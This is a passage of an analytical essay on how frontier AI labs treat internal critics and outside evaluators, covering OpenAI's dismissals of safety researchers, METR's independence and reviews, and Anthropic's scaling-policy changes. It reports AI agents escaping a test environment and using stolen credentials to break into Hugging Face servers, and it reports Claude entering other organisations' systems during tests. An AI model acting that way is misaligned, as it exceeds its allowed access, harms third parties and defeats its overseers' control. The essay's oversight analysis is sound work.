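The episode revealed that some former OpenAI employees had signed away the right to criticise the company and the right to mention having done so. The scarcity of criticism from former employees before May 2024 is therefore not good evidence that they had little to complain of. The equity that attracts critics to a company can also keep them quiet later, and the company doesn't have to threaten anyone until they leave.

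Few revelations followed the end of the secret clause. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about being unable to voice concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group gave few details of what had gone wrong. The signatories blamed confidentiality agreements. They may be right, since OpenAI had withdrawn only the ban on criticism, but it is also possible that some of them were worried about the company's direction and had no particular scandal to report.

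### Reorganisation

Superalignment was one of several safety teams that OpenAI broke up or rearranged. When Brundage left, the company spread the members of his team among other groups. Another team, preparedness, tested models for catastrophic risks. Its head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and the next head also stepped down. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI later advertised for a new head of preparedness.

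Technology companies reorganise constantly, and spreading safety staff around can put them closer to the people who build the models. But reorganising also disrupts their working relationships, even when nobody intends it to. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that frequent reorganisations cut ethics staff off from the colleagues they had spent months winning over. Staff who rely on persuasion rather than a manager's formal authority then have to start again.

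### Earlier dismissals

The best-known dismissal of a critic took place at Google in December 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a leaving date. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, while Gebru says it fired her. The dispute shifted from the paper's content to procedure. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers too late.

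The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cites a report that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had cleared of sensitive details and shown to three outside researchers for comment. He had earlier sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, but OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

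Sometimes the stated reason for firing a critic has nothing to do with information. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that early in 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company alleged sexual discrimination against a male employee, which Beiermeister denies. In such cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the company fired a critic for misconduct or used the accusation as a pretext to punish criticism.

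### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

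On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said that it was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its claim that it investigated thoroughly. OpenAI did not say publicly what any of the researchers had done.

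Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered on 8 October with a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the committee that can halt a release. In it, they deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him, verbally and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. According to the letter, nobody had handled an investigation like this before, the company was still working out its policies, and Korbak tried to follow them as they were at the time.

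Balesni had been trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says that board members and top executives knew about this work, that Balesni kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but that the department failed to do so. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to cut off the access.

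All three also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

The two accounts differ less than their tone suggests. The researchers don't dispute that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company or that Wang opened the email, but they deny that any of this broke the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes policies that were still changing. The dated text of those policies would probably settle much of the disagreement. Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, including the privacy of those involved and the risk of a lawsuit, but a company that withholds them can't expect outsiders to accept its account without evidence.

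The motive is harder to establish. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. This is plausible because two of them had worked on an embarrassing investigation. Wang's story fits this explanation less well, since an unwanted email login has little to do with outside evaluators. OpenAI had also invited METR in.

The job losses can have a chilling effect whatever the company's motive, because an employee who thinks three colleagues lost their jobs for conduct that was normal a month earlier is safer talking less to outsiders. Wang told the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. The evidence that staff did become more cautious comes mainly from the three, who had just lost their jobs but also knew their former colleagues well.

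Employees who dissent in large numbers have some protection, which one researcher talking to an outside evaluator lacks. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which popularised a term that Wang had coined. OpenAI could hardly have dismissed them all, and it had learned in November 2023 how much damage a mass departure could do.

### What changed in November

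The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors in the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. Altman had promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR.

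The work continued afterwards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo.

Outside assessors could talk to staff much less freely than an employee could. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to freely. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors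 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), says it cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which he says nobody forced on OpenAI, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

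The company did, in a way, answer the request for clear rules. An employee who wants to talk to Apollo now has a better idea of what is allowed, but the rules allow much less than the three had hoped. An employee with a complaint about a manager also has to get past a list that the company draws up.

### What ethics staff told interviewers

Public disputes involve unusual people and circumstances. The best evidence of what usually happens to dissent inside the companies comes from interviews with staff whose job is to raise ethical concerns.

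Ali and her co-authors spent about 40 hours in 2022 at talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, and 25 agreed to an interview. Twenty-one of them worked or had worked on ethics, and the other four worked in machine learning without that focus. Many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Four interviewees did not allow recording.

Few of the interviewees described open hostility. Engineers and product managers were mostly agreeable and said they wanted to help. But teams were organised around launching products, so a concern that might delay a launch was likely to go unaddressed. Managers rewarded things they could measure, and a harm that didn't happen is difficult to measure. Ali and colleagues call the interviewees "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for each change through personal persuasion. They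 also bore the risk personally, and those from marginalised backgrounds bore the most.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies within the previous three years. The interviewees had some success in making their work routine through release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but they had no authority over products. They got changes made when they could present an ethical problem as one of legal compliance or product quality, and were much less successful with other problems.

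This is what one would expect if companies first grant the demands that are easiest to meet. It also suggests that companies can absorb critics slowly, without threatening them. A critic who learns that only arguments about quality succeed will make more of them, and may eventually stop noticing other arguments.

Neither study is specifically about frontier labs. The smallest company in Ali's sample had about 6,000 employees, more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time. Many ethics staff have never criticised their employers in public. Safety researchers at a frontier lab may do better than ethics staff, because they can often measure what they worry about and some of their bosses share the worry. But the pressure to launch is probably no weaker there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners over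 six years and found that organisational support was still uneven.

Deng and Balayn both work at Microsoft, and one of Ali's co-authors worked at Google less than three years after Gebru's exit. Their employers evidently did not stop them from publishing unflattering research about the industry, though neither paper singles out the company they worked for.

### What a company may reasonably keep secret

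A lab without confidentiality rules would itself be dangerous. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without its safeguards. Safety critics, including Aschenbrenner, have often wanted more secrecy around weights. Investigators of an incident like the one at Hugging Face also handle details that would help an attacker.

The signatories of the 2024 letter accepted some limits on disclosure. According to VentureBeat, they asked companies to let employees discuss risks in public "provided trade secrets are protected", and to tolerate the release of confidential information only after other ways of reporting had failed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly treats trade secrets and security as interests to balance against disclosure, and recommends a clear procedure for reporting. It also notes that a company could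 release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the breach might not be reporting anything illegal.

Companies have set up internal channels for employees to raise concerns. Elon Musk's xAI promises in its safety framework that employees can report breaches anonymously and without retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" based on such promises, while noting that they give little detail. The score measures what a company has written down, so it can't show whether anyone has used the channel or what happened to those who did.

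### Objections that worked

Staff have sometimes changed what a company did. Google dropped Dragonfly, its planned censored search engine for China, after members of its privacy team objected in 2018 and about 1,400 employees signed a protest letter. The Wall Street Journal reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, repeatedly postponed launches of products, including search and voice features, that she thought were not ready. Unlike the ethics staff in the interview studies, Murati had the authority to delay a launch.

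Internal caution at Google held back a valuable chatbot for years. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built it around 2020 and wanted to release it, but executives refused, at least once saying that it fell short of the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 to found their own company.

Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. By March 2023 Google was preparing its own chatbot, Bard, and according to Bloomberg some reviewers on its responsible AI staff judged that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch. The reviewers had been useful to Google while waiting did it little competitive harm, or seemed to, but their objection lost most of its force within a few months once a rival had made waiting riskier.

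### Arguments that never become public

Most disagreements in a company are settled in meetings, and outsiders never hear about them. The ones that become public are disproportionately those the critic lost, because a researcher whose objection changed the product has no reason to resign over it.

Press coverage can make internal dissent look much less successful than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff raise 100 objections in a year and 40 succeed. If the press reports one of the successes and ten of the failures, readers who judge by the coverage will put the success rate at about 9 percent instead of 40.

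The record also undercounts defeats. OpenAI's exit contracts hid some, and the people who declined to talk to Ali because of their non-disclosure agreements may have had the worst stories. Employees who expect to lose may never object at all, leaving nothing to count. Companies would like credit for listening, but claiming it would mean admitting that they nearly released something dangerous.

Studies of whistleblowers also cover only cases that became known, so their figures can't be used to estimate the risk to a worried employee. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined cases across several industries and found that reporting harmed the whistleblower's career prospects in 43 to 57 percent of them. Only 13 percent reported anonymously, and whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent outsiders over time. The cases do suggest that people often report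 outside their organization after trying inside it, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2024.

A lab could correct much of this by letting an outside body count the written objections its staff raise before each release. The outside body would also report how many objections changed the release and how many of the objectors still worked at the lab a year later. These figures would reveal no trade secrets, and a company that listens to its critics could use them to show that it does.

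## Paying outside researchers and watchdogs

An outside body could count the objections inside a lab only if the lab let it see them. Most people who study frontier labs from outside also depend on the companies, whether for money, computing power or access to unreleased models. How much influence this gives a company depends on what it could withdraw and how much the outsider needs it.

| What the outsider receives | What the company can withdraw |
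|---|---|
| A research grant | The next grant, though not the work already published |
| Consulting fees | The contract, and the hope of another |
| Free computing | The means to run large experiments |
| Access to unreleased models and internal data | The evidence itself |
| A seat on an advisory body | The seat, or the whole body |
| Gifts from staff who own company shares | Nothing directly, because the money belongs to the donors |

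Researchers can replace a grant with money from other donors, and a university can rent chips if it can pay for them, but only the lab that built an unreleased model can give outsiders access to it.

The company can't cancel a shareholder's gift to a charity, but the gift is worth more when the company's share price is higher. A charity that relies on such gifts would reduce its own income if it campaigned successfully for a long halt in training, at least until its donors had sold their shares and invested the money elsewhere.

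Companies have used these powers. Imperial Tobacco helped pay for an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty until law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites this as a warning to computer scientists. It also mentions an advisory council that Google set up after protests about its military work and disbanded after a scandal over one proposed member.

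### Counting the professors

In "The Grey Hoodie Project", Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined how far academic research on AI, especially on its ethics, relied on large technology companies. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, in which Philip Morris covertly looked for European scientists with no earlier ties to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

They listed the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched the professors' websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to any financial tie, including past jobs, internships and company support for a doctorate. If a website gave too little information, they recorded the answer as unknown and left that professor out of the percentages.

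| Professors | Direct funding from a company | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77 of 149 (52 percent) | 125 of 148 (84 percent) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58 percent) | 75 of 85 (88 percent) |
| With at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness | 19 of 33 (58 percent) | 32 of 33 (97 percent) |

The 97 percent is much less striking when compared with the figure for AI professors in general. Ethics authors were no more likely than those professors to have had direct funding. They were more likely to have had some tie, but in a group of 33 the gap comes to about three people. The companies were funding AI research of every kind, and the people in computer science departments who write about AI ethics are mostly AI researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla included the middle row because they suspected something like this.

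About 44 percent of the professors published too little information to show whether they had received direct funding. If none of them had, the share with direct funding would fall from 52 to 29 percent among all professors and from 58 to 39 percent among ethics authors. The four universities are also among the richest and most prominent in the field, so the figures are weak evidence about others. The figures also describe academia around 2020, before OpenAI began selling access to its models.

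The companies were just as visible at ethics workshops and in journals. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Of 17 opinion pieces on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had an author with a financial tie to a large technology company.

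None of this shows that the money changed what anyone wrote, since the counts don't compare the work of funded and unfunded researchers. Abdalla and Abdalla rely instead on studies in medicine that have found that industry money biases results, and on the history of tobacco.

In 1954 the American tobacco companies took out an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They set up a research council, which by 1986 had provided more than $130 million in support and funded work that led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the effects of smoking. The people choosing the projects, often lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, but funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. A company can therefore distort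 a field without corrupting the papers it funds, by not paying for research that would hurt its business.

The Abdallas admit several weaknesses in the comparison. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of their internal documents. Nobody has comparable documents from the technology companies, and the Abdallas don't claim that those companies set out to influence academics. The harm from software is also much harder to trace than a death from lung cancer, and most people think technology has done more good than harm. The Abdallas kept the comparison partly because early readers had been defensive, and a "negative gut reaction" to tobacco made them take conflicts of interest more seriously. That effect is a reason to use the analogy in teaching, but it doesn't make the analogy more accurate.

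The comparison with tobacco fits AI safety less well than AI ethics. Tobacco companies paid to create doubt about whether their product was dangerous, while the heads of several frontier labs have said for years that their products might be dangerous. They don't need scientists to deny the risk, but they could still prefer research suggesting that the risk is manageable and that frontier lab employees are best placed to manage it.

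Mohamed Abdalla would have a tie under his own definition, since he had interned at Google and received support from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. He disclosed both the internship and the support.

### Research that companies do not pay for

Companies may be able to steer outside researchers without paying them. Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, argues that companies indirectly plan ethics research by people they don't employ. He takes the idea from the economist Cecilia Rikap, who uses the term "subordinated innovation network" for outside researchers whose work a dominant company steers and whose results it turns into products. On this view, companies decide in advance what counts as an ethical problem. Academics, charities and small firms then work on those problems, and the companies keep whatever is useful.

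Steinhoff points out that ethics guidelines constantly cover accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers already have technical fixes or can imagine some, but hardly mention care, welfare or the environment. This pattern is consistent with companies setting the agenda, but it would also appear if engineers wrote most of the guidelines and wrote about what they knew.

He also cites a survey of 211 software companies in which ethics guidelines had no notable effect on practice. This finding supports the older charge of ethics-washing better than it supports his own thesis, which requires that companies use at least some of the research.

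He argues more generally that a company has to increase the value of its capital or lose to competitors that do, so it can act ethically only where doing so is profitable. He notes that Karl Marx and Milton Friedman agree on this. But competition usually leaves a company some room to put ethics ahead of profit, particularly if it has loyal investors and a lead over its rivals. How much room it has is a question of fact that can't be settled by defining capital. Steinhoff calls his paper theoretical and says it would benefit from empirical work.

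Something like his network exists in AI safety. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI and says many of its projects may help advance the state of the art, though this is not their purpose. Most of its income comes from grants and donations, but it also has funding or contracts from large AI companies such as Google. A hard, well-made test is useful both to the public and to a company trying to build a model that can pass it.

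### Grants, foundations and shareholders

Direct grants from the companies have been small by their standards. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on controlling very capable AI, and it dissolved the team behind the grants five months later. Also in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several foundations to start an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million.

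Much larger sums may follow. The OpenAI Foundation said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to medical research and what it called AI resilience, without saying how much each would get. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar business. One percent of a trillion dollars is $10 billion, a thousand times OpenAI's grants of 2023. Nobody outside knows how much of the founders' money will go to AI safety, but even a small part of it could make Anthropic shareholders the main funders of the groups that criticise Anthropic.

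Some of the field's money already has a link of this kind. SE Gyges points out that Coefficient Giving, the main funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, to join Anthropic.

Recipients have had to decide which funding to refuse, and METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's runaway agents, has changed its position at least once. Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, said in a forum post that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift that an employee of a frontier company makes or directs.

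The stricter rule costs METR money, because lab employees are some of the richest people who care about its work. It also has a gap, since METR's wording covers employees but doesn't clearly bar donations from an outside investor in Anthropic or a founder who has left.

### How independent METR is

METR is funded by donations from foundations, pooled funds and individuals, and by a small contract from the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from an AI company, but it does accept large quantities of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Its staff include Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI complaining that his team was turning into an advocacy arm, so METR also gives people who fall out with a lab somewhere to work.

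SE Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. The labs sell tokens, so a gift of tokens is worth millions of dollars. METR works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff, and has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. SE Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated. METR grew out of an organisation that Coefficient Giving funded, and received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving also funded. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

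The argument about the grant is the weakest of these. SE Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes that this can't be proved. The social ties are harder to dismiss, since METR reports them itself and people find it unpleasant to accuse their friends of negligence. SE Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees compared with Anthropic's thousands.

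The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR would survive, because its salaries come from elsewhere and it does other research, including a trial of whether AI tools make programmers faster. But it would lose its evidence about Anthropic's models. Anthropic would be embarrassed, having promised the access in public, but it could recover from that more easily than METR could learn about a model it isn't allowed to test.

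METR has gained better terms over time. When it tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, it worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the labs. It later insisted that nobody should call those tests audits. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

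In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people, about a sixth of METR's staff. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports that the six have company laptops and desks, and that Anthropic has given up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data and how its models are built, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

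Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial standard, apart from the tokens. The operational standard is harder to meet for an evaluator that works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic has also chosen Accenture, a consulting firm that has been its business partner since 2025, as an evaluator.

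### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's investigation of the break-in was unusual because the harm was to another company, Hugging Face, which had its own records and its own reasons to talk. OpenAI could limit what METR saw, but it could no longer decide whether the public heard about the incident. By contrast, when a company asks for a review of its own risk report, nobody outside the company has their own copy of the evidence.

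The findings also reached a wider audience than most evaluations do, and OpenAI could not undo this by refusing to invite METR back. On 30 September, METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing entitled "Rogue AI". Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems do.

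The episode also showed that the consequences of cooperation can fall on a lab's staff rather than on the outside group. METR continued working with OpenAI, while OpenAI's contact for the investigation was one of the three researchers the company dismissed that autumn.

The same summer, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material to share with METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had not yet criticised anything, but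 the prospect of its review made the company check more carefully.

### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them.

| Published | What METR examined | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2026 | Whether models could automate research, from the February report | Risk very low, but the report did not show it |
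| 20 October 2026 | Whether models might act against their makers' intentions, from the August report | Risk probably low, but the evidence could not rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research again, from the August report | Risk low, but models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

In the May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff, conducted in a way that made the answers hard to interpret, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests had found Claude Opus 4.6 incapable of such research in important fields, and because nobody had reported the model automating one of those fields since its release.

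Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were harsher in October. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a reassurance that would weaken as models became more capable. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

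The authors wrote this under the old terms, using only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the authors changed some wording but none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing such an unflattering verdict when it could have suppressed it. But if a company did veto a review, readers might see no sign of it.

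These reviews are evidence against the idea that METR's friendships have made it harmless. SE Gyges wrote in September, before the two most critical reviews appeared. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion every time, as it had in its first such review in October 2025. The most likely reason is that the conclusion was correct, since models that can't cause a catastrophe are safe however badly a company argues for this. Still, because METR has always agreed, nobody has yet seen what happens when it tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous.

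### What Anthropic kept back

On the same day as its November review, METR published a longer study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

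They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80 percent of the speed-up. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

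Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't fully learn why METR settled on a figure of about two because, according to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The work had begun before Anthropic announced its narrower rules, and the company had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

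Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Safety critics can hardly object to that in principle, because publishing such information would make the race worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. The less evidence readers can check, the more they have to trust the people who saw it, which makes METR's donors, friendships and free tokens matter more.

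METR (2026) describes a further limit that it imposes on itself by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes companies more willing to share information, but it also leaves a worried evaluator with few colleagues to consult.

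Access did let METR tell the public things they could not have learned otherwise. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR worked out from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Similarly, examples missing from the public version had led the October reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. In both cases the public version was more reassuring than the private one.

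### Whether a review has changed a release

METR's clearest effect has been on documents. In October 2025, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review of that report several times as they exchanged drafts and evidence. After the May review, METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR also published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, along with what OpenAI did in response.

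The November review may have had a larger effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, in an amended share-sale filing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic did not concede that METR had been right about July. It said it based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

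There is little sign that any of these reviews delayed or stopped a model. The May review appeared after Opus 4.6 went on sale. The two reviews of the August report covered models as they stood on 15 July, and came out about fourteen and sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic really is moving at twice its old speed, it now makes as much progress in sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two, so a review on that schedule describes a model the company has largely moved past.

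The six evaluators inside Anthropic could in principle do better, because they can watch a model while the company is still training it. They can publish what they find, but they have no power to delay a release, and the announced terms don't require Anthropic to wait for them.

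## Adopting the critics' demands in part

An outside evaluator who can't delay a release has to hope that the company will stop on its own when the results are bad. Safety critics have been asking frontier labs to stop in such cases since at least 2023. The labs adopted part of this demand in writing, so we can trace which parts they kept and dropped.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that governments would impose if the labs did not agree quickly. They wrote, in the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, that such decisions "must not be delegated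 to unelected tech leaders". They also quoted OpenAI's statement from a month earlier that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they added computing power, and replied that this point had come.

No frontier lab paused, and Musk founded a new one, xAI, the same year. But in May, about two months after the call for a pause, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publicly accepted the critics' worry. They signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

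Companies can more easily accept a pause that starts only when a test finds something dangerous. A survey cited in *Coordinated Pausing* found that 93 percent of 51 experts thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The paper proposes that a lab whose model fails such a test stop some of its work and tell the other labs, which would stop related work too. None would resume until adequate safeguards were in place. The companies adopted the idea of a trigger in their safety frameworks but mostly left out the part about rivals stopping together.

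### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy described several levels of danger and specified safeguards for them. Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since then.

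| Version | What Anthropic would do if its safeguards fell behind |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not "train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Keep or deploy a model only with the safeguards it required, and act promptly if it could not put them in place at once |
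| 3.0 to 3.4, February to July 2026 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; "we cannot commit" to the wider recommendations "unilaterally" |

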